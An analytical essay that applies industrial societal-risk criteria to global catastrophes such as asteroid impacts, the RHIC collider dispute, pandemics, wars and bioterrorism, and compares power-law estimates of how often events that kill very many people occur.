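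The limit also depends on whose deaths are counted. A country with a million inhabitants that counted only its own dead would plot human extinction at N = 1,000,000. The British line would then allow a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year, 8,000 times higher than if the country counted everyone. The Dutch line would allow a frequency 64 million times higher. A small country could therefore host a hazard to the whole world and judge it tolerable, while a large country applying the same rule to its own dead would judge the same hazard intolerable.

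Two papers on engineering risk explain why the usual criteria handle disasters on this scale badly. *Legal framework considerations in the development of risk acceptance criteria* (2009) argues that such criteria are primarily political constructs, which reflect the law and politics of the jurisdiction that takes the risk and absorbs the consequences. In a worldwide disaster, most of the people who absorb the consequences live under other governments. Reid (2011), in *Acceptance criteria for risks of disasters with widespread effects*, considers projects whose costs, risks and benefits can spread beyond the regulator's jurisdiction. When they spread that widely, it may be hard to hold the people who made the decision accountable or liable. HSE's line works partly because a company that exceeds it faces an inspector and a court, and extending the line to global disasters would not extend that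 enforcement.

HSE's limit is a rate per year. This suits a plant that runs for decades under a regulator who can close it if near misses become too common, but a bomb test is over in a second. Someone applying a limit of 1.3 × 10⁻¹² per year to a test could allow it the whole year's risk or only one second's share, which is about 30 million times smaller. The formula doesn't determine which is right, or how often a government may take a new one-off risk after the last one has turned out well.

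### Judging an asteroid as if it were a factory

One official body has applied industrial limits to a global disaster. In January 2000 Britain's science minister asked three people to advise on asteroids and comets that come close to the Earth. The Task Force on potentially hazardous Near Earth Objects (2000) considered the impact of an object one kilometre across, which would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide and might kill a quarter of the world's population, then 1.5 billion people. It concluded that, by safety standards used in the United Kingdom, a disaster of this size would "significantly exceed a tolerable level" even if it happened only once in 100,000 years. An industrial operator responsible for such a risk would have to reduce it.

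The report does not give the size of the excess, but it can be calculated from the British line, 0.01/N. At 1.5 billion deaths, that limit is 6.7 × 10⁻¹² per year. A frequency of once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ per year, is 1.5 million times higher. Under HSE's older line, 0.1/N, it would be 150,000 times higher than the limit.

The Task Force's report contains no F-N graph, so it is unclear which of these lines the Task Force had in mind. The four annexes cover the history of the subject, past impacts and near misses, telescopes, and space missions. The bibliography lists a 1999 discussion draft of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 1998 research report on societal risk by Ball and Floyd, and a 1997 talk by N. J. Holloway on how tolerable the risk from impacts is. Any calculation behind the judgement probably came from one of these.

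The judgement does not depend on the exact figures for a one-kilometre object. The Task Force reproduced estimates by the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison for impacts of several sizes, and all are far above the British line. At slope -1, the factor by which an estimate exceeds the line equals the expected deaths per year divided by C.

| Impact | Deaths | Average interval (years) | Expected deaths per year | Times over 0.01/N |
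|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the 1908 explosion over Siberia | 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Large regional disaster | 500,000 | 25,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Global disaster, if 600 metres is enough to cause one | 1.5 billion | 70,000 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| Global disaster, if it takes 1.5 kilometres | 1.5 billion | 500,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Global disaster, if it takes 5 kilometres | 1.5 billion | 6 million | 250 | 25,000 |
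| Similar to the impact that killed the dinosaurs | 6 billion | 100 million | 60 | 6,000 |

The three rows for a global disaster are alternative guesses about how large an asteroid must be to cause one, and they differ by a factor of more than 80. The death toll is at least as uncertain. Baum (2018) surveyed the literature in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* and found that it concentrates on physical and environmental effects. It leaves out some of the ways people might die, such as a nuclear war started by mistake after an asteroid explodes. But even a 1,000-fold error would not bring any of these impacts under the British line.

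Using a different line would change the result much more. The impact's frequency of once in 100,000 years is exactly the floor that Australian engineers set in 2003 for existing dams, so a dam owner there could have tolerated a failure as frequent as this impact. That frequency is ten times the American floor, 10,000 times Hong Kong's cut-off and about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the Dutch limit. Counting only British deaths makes less difference. A quarter of Britain's population in 2000 was about 15 million people. The British line allows 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year for that many deaths, and the impact's frequency would still be 15,000 times that limit.

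The campaign group Spaceguard UK made the same comparison in a press statement carried by SpaceNews (2000), saying that the risk was well above HSE's limits for nuclear power and the transport of hazardous goods. It valued the lives lost to one-kilometre impacts at £120 million a year. At one impact every 100,000 years, that is £12 trillion per impact, which works out to £8,000 a life if 1.5 billion people die or £800,000 if 15 million die. The group was therefore probably counting only British deaths.

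Harry Atkinson, the chairman of the Task Force, later wrote in *Risks to the Earth from impacts of asteroids and comets* that if a company "owned" the asteroid, the authorities would prosecute it for failing to reduce the risk. He compared the asteroid with the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose designers first aimed to keep the frequency of a meltdown below once in 100,000 years. That frequency later seemed too high, and the owners spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lowering it.

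The comparison is a good reason to spend money on the asteroid risk, but HSE's line applies to someone who creates a hazard, profits from it and can be told to stop. Asteroids have no such owner. A factory's owner can close it if it exceeds the line, but a government has no equivalent option for asteroids. Only the industrial rule's duty to take reasonable measures still applies, and a government might accept that duty without a limit line because telescopes cost little relative to a risk of 15,000 expected deaths a year.

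A 1999 briefing from the UK Parliament's science office had already questioned comparisons between impacts and familiar dangers. Its graph of deaths per event against probability placed a global impact beyond a boundary marked as the edge of human experience. The office doubted that comparing such an event with car accidents was an effective way to win public support. This doubt was about persuasion, and HSE's criteria are a closer comparison than car accidents because they cover rare events that kill many people at once, but they are also based on events within human experience.

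The verdict had little visible effect on policy. The UK government's *Government response to the Report of the Task Force* (2001) answered all 14 recommendations, on telescopes, space missions and international bodies, but did not discuss whether the risk was tolerable. According to Times Higher Education's *Asteroid hazard prompts cash call* (2001), the science minister told the House of Lords that a risk of this kind did not easily justify much new money. HSE would not have accepted that answer from an operator whose risk was 1.5 million times over the limit.

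British officials continued the analysis country by country. Crowther, Tremayne-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Societal Risk Evaluation Of The Near Earth Object Impact Hazard*, wanted governments to be able to compare impacts with earthquakes and extreme weather. They estimated the risk from direct hits using each country's size and population, and the risk from tsunamis using the area of ocean from which a wave could reach its coast. They judged Britain's risk from direct hits high enough to oblige the country to study it in more detail. Countries on the same ocean had similar tsunami risks, so the paper suggested that they pool their work. It also warned that some densely populated countries with long coastlines had no means of estimating their own risk. National estimates are useful for emergency planning, but no single country's figure shows the total for a global disaster.

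### What the surveys changed

Asteroid surveys have since lowered the estimated risk. A frequency of once in 100,000 years is an average over all large asteroids near the Earth, and it applies only to those whose orbits are unknown. Once astronomers have worked out an orbit, they can usually say whether the object will hit the Earth in the coming decades. The Task Force estimated that there were about 1,000 objects more than a kilometre across. Astronomers already knew the orbits of over 400, none of them likely to hit within 50 years. If only the remaining objects are counted, the excess over the British line at the time was closer to 900,000 than to 1.5 million.

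Morrison (2002) reported that the American survey had found more than half of a population of 1,000 to 1,200. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* says that none of the asteroids found by then threatens the Earth this century. In 2011 NASA announced that it had found more than 90%. If the remaining tenth carries a tenth of the original risk, the excess for a one-kilometre asteroid falls to about 150,000.

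Comets limit how far asteroid surveys can reduce the risk. The Task Force estimated the risk from comets at 10 to 30% of the risk from asteroids. Some comets come from the outer solar system on orbits so long that nobody has seen them before, and astronomers might detect them less than a year before impact. Even if these comets made up only 1% of the original risk, the remaining risk would still be 15,000 times over the British line after astronomers had found every asteroid. Reaching the line would require a reliable way to deflect comets at short notice. A government that took the extended line literally would therefore have to call the risk intolerable for the foreseeable future, however much it spent on telescopes.

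### Three in a million

At least one scientist reportedly set a limit on the chance of global catastrophe he would accept. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction that burned the atmosphere or the oceans. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

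In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reports that he could find no such calculation. The Los Alamos analysis gave physical reasons why the reaction could not sustain itself and recommended further work, but it gave no basis for deriving a probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had taken part in the original work, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

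The number is worthless as an estimate, but it may still show what risk Compton would have accepted. Kent notes that Compton never corrected the interview, although it made him look ready to gamble with everyone's life. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a chance of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. The British line, extended to that population, gives a limit of 4 × 10⁻¹² per year, roughly 700,000 times lower. But Compton was weighing the risk against a world war, which no chemical company can do, and his threshold applied to a single decision rather than to each year of operation. His threshold is only three times the frequency that the Bureau of Reclamation now uses as the floor for dams.

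### The collider dispute

Kent's main subject was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State and smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. For that to happen, stable strange matter would have to exist, and a negatively charged form of it would have to last long enough and come out of the collisions. It would then have to survive being slowed down and start a runaway reaction. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to reject the early steps.

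Two groups also used evidence that did not depend wholly on theory to derive upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years. Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon. Cosmic rays have been hitting it for 4.5 billion years, and some of those collisions resemble the ones in the collider, so the Moon would be gone if such collisions easily made killer strangelets. A panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars, and its main bound was 2 in 100 million.

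The physicists described these bounds as very reassuring. The CERN panel called its figure "a safe and stringent upper bound" and wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is the running time at which a risk of two in 100 million per ten years adds up to one expected catastrophe, so the bound is compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth during that time. Busza's group derived three bounds from more and less cautious assumptions, and wrote that the two weaker ones, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error".

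In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how careful scientists could have made that mistake. On the most cautious assumptions, the expected number of dangerous strangelets that would have reached the Moon is about 10,000 times the chance p of a catastrophe at the collider, so the Moon's chance of surviving is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ᵖ. If a catastrophe were nearly certain, that chance would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, so the Moon's survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if p is 1 in 10,000, the exponent is only -1 and the Moon would have survived with a probability of 37%, so its survival rules out a large risk but is almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

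After Kent's criticism, Busza's group withdrew the reassuring descriptions. In its revised paper, the group tightened the bounds tenfold, to between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion, and stated that it was not attempting to decide what upper limit was acceptable. It now relied on the theoretical arguments, which it considered sufficient by themselves. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003. Kent was a party to the dispute, but the quotations and arithmetic are easy to check, and the group conceded his main point in its revision.

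### Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Kent then asked how small a bound on the risk would have to be, and began by multiplying the bound by the world population, then six billion. The CERN panel's 2 in 100 million becomes 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the revised Brookhaven bounds becomes 60,000. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it by asking whether politicians would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. Kent thought not, and guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths. If losing N people at once is at least N times as bad as losing one, and people don't prefer a gamble with lives to a certain loss of the same expected size, then a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

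Kent next borrowed a limit from existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk from a nuclear waste site to be below 1 in 100,000 per year, asked operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million, and set a separate limit of one in a million for rare natural events that could damage the site. These limits protect the most exposed group, typically a few people to a few hundred. Kent took an accident that kills about five people and concluded that it is not acceptable under existing policy more often than once in a million years. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year. Dividing by six billion people gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounded to 10⁻¹⁵ per year. An acceptable risk would have to be well below that, and allowing for future generations would lower the figure to 10⁻²².

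Kent's calculation is equivalent to extending a criterion line with slope -1, although Kent didn't draw an F-N curve. The anchor point is five deaths at one in a million per year, so C is 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.01 for HSE's line. That 2,000-fold difference in C is the only reason Kent's limit is so much stricter than HSE's, which is 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per year for six billion deaths.

The anchor is also the weakest part of the derivation, because the Board's limits are for individual risk and are the same whether the exposed group has five members or 300. The calculation gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 300 people, and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ with five people and the Board's upper limit of 1 in 100,000. One in a million is also the level at which HSE stops asking for improvements to individual risk. Kent's result is stricter than the second British line, below which a transport committee called risks negligible. That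 line is a thousand times below the older limit of 0.1/N, so at six billion deaths it gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 17 times Kent's figure. Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore more naturally read as the level at which a regulator would stop being concerned than as the level at which it would shut down the machine.

Whether the collider bounds pass depends on the rule, as the next table shows for a ten-year run and six billion deaths. Under the asteroid test, a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed this test at the time.

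| Rule | Highest chance allowed over ten years | Weakest revised Brookhaven bound (1 in 100,000) | CERN panel's main bound (2 in 100 million) | Strongest revised Brookhaven bound (2 in 100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dam floor | 10⁻⁵ | on the limit | below | below |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 times over | twice over | below |
| British line, 0.01/N | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 600,000 times over | 1,200 times over | slightly over |
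| Kent's limit | 10⁻¹⁴ | a billion times over | two million times over | 2,000 times over |

A bound gives only the highest the risk could be, so the collider could have been safe even if the bound was too high to show it. Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current physics was right. Kent's test was whether one would go ahead if the risk were known to equal the bound. If not, the case for safety has to rest on something other than the bound, which in this dispute was theory. How far anyone can trust such a theoretical argument is a separate problem.

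### The objections Kent considered

Some of Kent's colleagues objected that the calculation counts the risk but leaves out the benefits of the research. Kent partly agreed. New physics might one day save many lives, and a small chance of that could outweigh an even smaller chance of catastrophe. But this would be an argument that the risk is worth taking, whereas the physicists had said it was negligible. The question about 120 certain deaths also already includes the benefits, since people who would refuse to accept those deaths know they would be giving up the research.

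Others said that limits this strict would halt science and much else. Kent replied that nobody had tried to meet them. In Kent's view, more theoretical work and a cautious series of early experiments could probably have tightened the collider bounds a great deal, and governments could revise the policy if a consistent one later proved impossible. This reply is reasonable for a collider, where physicists can calculate what ought to happen and look for natural versions of the experiment. It is less convincing as a general rule, because Kent gave no example of an activity shown to meet 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

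Another objection was that people value more than survival. They climb mountains and drive fast, and perhaps humanity should also accept some risk for a fuller life. Kent answered that policy counts deaths because nearly everyone agrees that they matter, and no other measure has as much support. Climbers also choose to take their risk, whereas any risk from a collider would fall on the whole world without people having chosen it.

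The asteroid test was the objection with the most practical appeal, because experiments might be able to meet the limit it sets. Kent found it unconvincing, though he knew thoughtful people on both sides. Everyone now alive will die within about 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that the deaths were few compared with natural ones. The test also assumes that people must accept the risk from asteroids, although astronomers were already looking for ways to reduce it. The figures reproduced by the British Task Force make the test even harder to defend. On those figures, an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is 6,000 times over the British line, so the test treats as acceptable a risk that would be intolerable if a company were responsible for it.

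## How often do events that kill millions happen?

An analyst needs a hazard's F-N curve to judge it against a criterion line. For a chemical plant, the analyst can build the curve from the failure rates of valves and tanks. Nobody can do this for a war or a pandemic, so researchers fit a formula to past events and extend it to death tolls larger than any in the record.

### Power laws

The usual formula is a power law:

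F(N) = F₀ × (N/N₀)^-a

F₀ is the frequency at a death toll N₀ for which there is reasonable evidence, and the exponent a determines how fast the frequency falls as N rises. This formula estimates actual frequencies, although a criterion line, which gives the frequencies a regulator permits, has the same form.

Suppose events with at least a million deaths happen once in 50 years. The next table shows how often events with at least a billion deaths would then happen under different exponents. Its last column counts only events with at least a million deaths and caps the toll at eight billion.

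| Exponent a | Yearly frequency of a billion or more deaths | Average interval (years) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 in 10,000 | 1,600 | 3.6 million |
| 0.7 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 6,300 | 940,000 |
| 1 | 2 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 1.5 | 6 in 10 million | 1.6 million | 60,000 |

If the starting frequency is wrong by a factor of two, so is every frequency in the table. Changing the exponent from 1 to 0.5 makes a billion deaths 32 times more frequent.

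Without the cap, the expected deaths in the first three rows would be infinite. At an exponent of 1, as on the British line, each tenfold step in N adds the same amount to the total, so the total grows without limit. At 0.5, each step adds about 3.2 times as much as the one before it. The steps shrink and the total converges only if the exponent is above 1. The size of the world population makes the real average finite, but that average then depends on the frequency of events near the cap. In the first row, events that kill more than 800 million people account for 85% of the expected deaths, although no such event is on record.

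If a hazard's exponent is below 1, its F-N curve also falls more slowly than the British criterion line, which has a slope of -1. With an exponent of 0.5, the ratio of the hazard's frequency to the limit is 32 times as high at a billion deaths as at a million.

Epidemics grow by multiplication, which is one reason to expect a power law. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the death toll can follow a power law even when the growth rate varies only modestly. Suppose a toll grows from X₀ to X₀e^(rt) over a time t, and the growth rate r differs between diseases, with an average of m and a probability e^(-s/m) of exceeding any value s. The toll exceeds N when r is greater than ln(N/X₀)/t, which has probability (N/X₀)^(-1/(mt)). This is a power law with exponent 1/(mt). If health authorities halve the time for which an epidemic grows unchecked, they double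 the exponent, which reduces the largest epidemics far more than the small ones. The derivation assumes that a disease never runs short of people to infect, so it is of little use for tolls near the world population.

### Seventy-two epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for almost two fifths of the deaths listed. If the underlying distribution had a finite average, the largest event's share of the total should shrink towards zero as the list grows, but in this data it did not.

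Since no epidemic can kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the death tolls before fitting a curve, so that the world population of 7.7 billion corresponds to infinity. The stretching barely alters the tolls in the record. The Black Death moves from 137.5 to 138.7 million, while a toll of seven billion would become about 18 billion. They then fitted a standard curve for extremes to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. The fitted exponent was about 0.62. After converting the result back, they estimated an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics of this size, compared with 13.9 million from averaging the record. They call the higher figure a "shadow mean" because it includes disasters that are possible but have not yet happened.

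They report the inverse of the exponent as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either way give exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the fit alone does not rule out a finite average. They acknowledge that more data could give a finite average, but say the risk would still be extremely erratic.

Their count for Covid-19 is also far too low. It was 133,500 deaths as of April 2020, below the threshold for the fit. The World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, which would make Covid-19 the sixth deadliest epidemic in the list. Correcting the count barely changes the exponent. The simplest estimate, a pure power law starting at 200,000 deaths, gives 0.40 without Covid-19 and 0.39 with it. The choice of curve matters more. For the same epidemics that give 0.40 with the pure power law, the more flexible curve that Cirillo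 and Taleb used gives 0.62.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the list and questioned whether it shows a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits at least as well. Its tail is heavy but bends downward, and its average is finite. Corral simulated sets of 72 epidemics from it and could not tell them apart from the real list. A power law is a special case of this log-normal tail, so the log-normal can never fit worse. Its good fit is therefore only weak evidence that the bend is real, but it does show that the data do not rule out a bend.

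The power-law and log-normal curves are hard to distinguish where there are data. With Corral's parameters, a list of 72 epidemics should contain about six with at least ten million deaths under the power law and about five under the log-normal, and the actual number is six. For a billion deaths or more, the expected numbers are 1.2 and 0.2, a sevenfold difference. The actual number is zero, but 72 epidemics are too few to show which curve is right.

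### Epidemics by intensity

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger dataset and a different measure. They collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For each of the 182 with a known death toll, they calculated an intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the duration in years. Intensity has no upper bound, so they did not need to stretch the data. They found a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71, which hardly changed when they altered every historical figure at random by up to 50%.

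They let the number of new epidemics per year vary over time, and it varied ninefold. At the rate recorded from 2000 to 2019, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years at the rate around 1918. They expect an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 once in 59 years. If Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, they expect an epidemic of that higher intensity once in 209 years.

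These results do not translate directly into an F-N curve, because intensity is a yearly death rate rather than an event's total deaths. The 1918 influenza's intensity, 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year, would mean about 46 million deaths a year today. Extending the fit to a billion deaths a year gives an interval of about 3,600 years. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population now has an average interval of under 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine or treatment takes a year to develop and begin distributing.

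### Simulated pandemics

Another approach is to simulate epidemics that could have happened but didn't. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues did this in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a 2023 working paper that later became a book chapter, using models from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model randomly selects the properties of a new influenza virus or coronavirus and the place where it first infects people, then simulates its spread through travel networks and the public response. Repeating this produced 100,000 simulated versions of next year.

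| Deaths from a respiratory pandemic | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 6.3% |
| 10 million or more | 4.2% |
| 25 million or more | 2.6% |
| 100 million or more | 0.6% |
| 220 million or more | 0.1% |

This curve gets steeper on an F-N graph as the number of deaths rises. Its local exponent is about 0.2 between one and ten million deaths, about 1 between 25 and 100 million, and above 2 between 100 and 220 million. The average number of deaths a year is therefore finite even without a cap at the world population. It is 2.5 million, and 68% of those deaths come from pandemics that kill more than 50 million people, which make up only 1.4% of the simulated events.

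Madhav and colleagues put the yearly probability of another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2 to 3%, or once in 33 to 50 years. They mention 6.5 million reported deaths beside this estimate, but in their tables a pandemic that kills at least that many people occurs about once in 21 years. A yearly probability of 2 to 3% corresponds to tolls of roughly 20 to 35 million, so their estimate makes sense only if it includes deaths that nobody attributed to the virus at the time.

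The steep end of the curve depends heavily on assumptions about behaviour. Madhav and colleagues note that in a massive pandemic, governments might reduce the death toll by imposing harsher measures than any in the model, or society might collapse, which would increase it. Their confidence intervals cover only the random error from sampling the simulated years. The model also leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and diseases unknown to science.

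The following table extends each of these curves to a billion deaths. For the curves fitted to the 72 epidemics, it uses the average rate of epidemics since 429 BC.

| Curve | Average interval between pandemics with a billion or more deaths (years) |
|---|---|
| Corral, power law | 2,000 |
| Marani and colleagues, for a billion deaths in one year | 3,600 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 9,000 |
| Corral, log-normal | 13,000 |
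| Madhav and colleagues, continuing the slope beyond 110 million deaths | 33,000 |

These estimates differ by a factor of about 16. The British line allows a billion deaths once in 100 billion years, and even the lowest estimate is three million times that limit. It is also three times the loosest limit, the Australian floor for existing dams. Natural pandemics would therefore fail an industrial test whichever exponent is right, as the Task Force's asteroid did.

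### Old death counts and modern medicine

The historical record is incomplete, and chroniclers were more likely to record huge epidemics than small ones. The missing small epidemics make the tail look heavier than it is. Corral found only one epidemic in the list between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by altering every toll at random by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics, and the average stayed infinite. These tests address random errors, but Corral objects that resampling a biased list cannot remove the bias. Corral ran a better check by repeating the analysis for 1485 to 2000, where the record is more even and the Black Death is absent. The exponent hardly changed, at 0.33 instead of 0.34.

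Missing records distort the rate of epidemics more than they distort the exponent. The list has 25 epidemics above the threshold of 200,000 deaths in almost 2,450 years, or about one a century. If Covid-19 is counted at its true death toll, about seven began after 1900, or nearly six a century. Using the modern rate would shorten Cirillo and Taleb's interval between epidemics that kill a billion people from 9,000 years to under 2,000.

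Population growth also makes the frequency of such events harder to estimate. The Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, which would be 2.7 billion today. Scaled in the same way, the plague of Justinian in the sixth century would have killed 2.2 billion. By this measure, two pandemics with at least a billion deaths have happened in about 2,450 years. Corral doubts that the scaling is valid, since the plague of Athens could spread only through the population of Greece, not the world's. But nobody knows how an epidemic's toll grows with population if not in proportion to it.

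Medicine has changed too. *When models and reality clash* (2024), by the REPPARE research group at the University of Leeds, criticises the simulations of Madhav and colleagues for relying on data from before antibiotics and for producing death tolls with no precedent in modern history. The simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year, almost twice the 1.3 million from tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infection. The group also argues that much of the apparent rise in outbreaks comes from better detection, since laboratories had no quick genetic tests before the 1980s. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* points out that another estimate, of 3.3 million deaths a year from outbreaks since 1918, is almost ten times higher because it includes the 1918 influenza.

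With a heavy tail, one event is expected to dominate the average, so this is not by itself a sign of error. In the simulations, a pandemic with more than 50 million deaths has a yearly probability of about 1.4%. If that had been the risk since 1920, there would still have been a nearly one in four chance of no such pandemic, so a century without one doesn't prove much. A stronger objection is that modern medicine has changed epidemics. If antibiotics and vaccines shorten how long epidemics grow, they raise the exponent, and a fit to old epidemics will overstate the largest death tolls. Marani and colleagues left out every epidemic after 1945 because treatments had changed how epidemics ended. This makes their sample more consistent, but it describes a world without modern medicine.

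Faster travel, by contrast, helps diseases spread. In 2003, one guest in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, and six of them took international flights. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they might given recent environmental change, the interval between epidemics like that of 1918 would fall from 400 years to 127. Nobody has measured whether faster medicine or faster travel has more effect on the largest pandemics.

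A simple average over recent decades avoids some of these problems. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, averages the share of the world population that epidemics killed each year from 1900 to 2023. Applied to the 2021 population, that average gives 2.28 million deaths a year, close to the simulated 2.5 million. The post also finds that, over a longer record of 524 years, 14 years account for half of the total when each year's deaths are measured as a share of the population. A reader asked whether the worst years reflected European diseases reaching the Americas, which could not happen again in the same way.

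The fits also treat epidemics as independent events, although plague returned to Europe repeatedly and war helped spread the 1918 influenza. Such dependence need not change the long-run frequency, but 72 dependent epidemics contain less information than 72 independent ones, so the true uncertainty is wider than the standard errors suggest. The count also depends on where one event ends and the next begins. Cirillo and Taleb count HIV as a single epidemic with 30 million deaths over a century, whereas Madhav and colleagues exclude it as an endemic disease.

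### Wars

Researchers fitted curves like these to wars long before they fitted them to epidemics. In the 1940s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars break out at random, at a steady average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tested both ideas with modern methods and found them largely correct.

Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. One began about every two years, and the exponent for the larger wars was about 0.53. Extending the fit gives a war with a billion battle deaths roughly once in 2,000 years. The data include only battle deaths, which excludes most of the civilians who died in the Second World War, so an F-N curve for all deaths would be higher.

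Clauset tested whether the absence of a world war since 1945 shows that large wars have become rarer. In simulations with a constant risk of war, peaceful periods of this length were common. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change. Nuclear deterrence or trade may still have had an effect, but there have been too few wars to reveal one. Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), where they first used their stretching method. In 2,000 years of wars, they found no trend in the time between the largest ones, and they estimated that the true average toll is considerably higher than the recorded average.

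Extending the curve to a billion deaths is harder to justify for wars than for epidemics. A disease can spread until there is no one left to infect, but a war stops when a government surrenders or runs out of weapons. Before 1945, no army had the means to kill a billion people. Nuclear arsenals raised the largest possible death toll, and nineteenth-century wars provide no evidence of how often leaders would use them.

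### Craters and ash

Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave physical evidence that goes back much further than written records. Geologists can date craters and ash deposits that are millions of years old, and astronomers can count asteroids directly. Researchers therefore know fairly well how often impacts of a given size happen, even sizes that no human has witnessed. Most of the uncertainty is about how many people an impact would kill.

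Even physical records, such as those of volcanic eruptions, can be misread. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated that eruptions of at least a trillion tonnes of material happen on average once in 17,000 years, with a range from 5,200 to 48,000. Earlier estimates were 45,000 years or longer. The estimate changed largely because the 2018 study accounted more carefully for eruptions missing from the record. Records of old epidemics also have gaps, and these are harder to fill because historians cannot recover deaths that nobody wrote down, while geologists can look for more deposits.

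### From small attacks to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended a power law much further than the other studies did. They wanted to estimate roughly how likely biological weapons are to cause human extinction, so they could compare spending on that risk with spending on smaller attacks.

For terrorism, they took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on chemical and biological attacks and assumed one attack per year. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^-0.5, or about 1.4 in 100,000. They assumed that one in ten such attacks would lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed one new war every two years. They attributed a tenth of the largest wars to biological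 weapons and again assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million.

Both calculations start the power law at a single death, and the results depend heavily on this choice. The paper cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents over about four decades, of which only one, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. If fatal attacks happen once in 40 years instead of every year, the estimate for terrorism falls 40-fold. The estimate for wars, by contrast, is too low, because the standard dataset includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The power law should start there, which raises the estimate 17-fold. The results depend just as heavily on the exponent. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 for terrorism lowers the estimated frequency of attacks that kill five billion people about ninefold.

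The terrorism data also mix deaths with injuries. The paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is the nerve gas attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which injured thousands but killed only about a dozen. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude also assumes that the same factors limit small and large attacks. Anthrax can kill only the people exposed to its release, but a contagious engineered virus would keep spreading, so the two kinds of attack probably do not lie on one curve.

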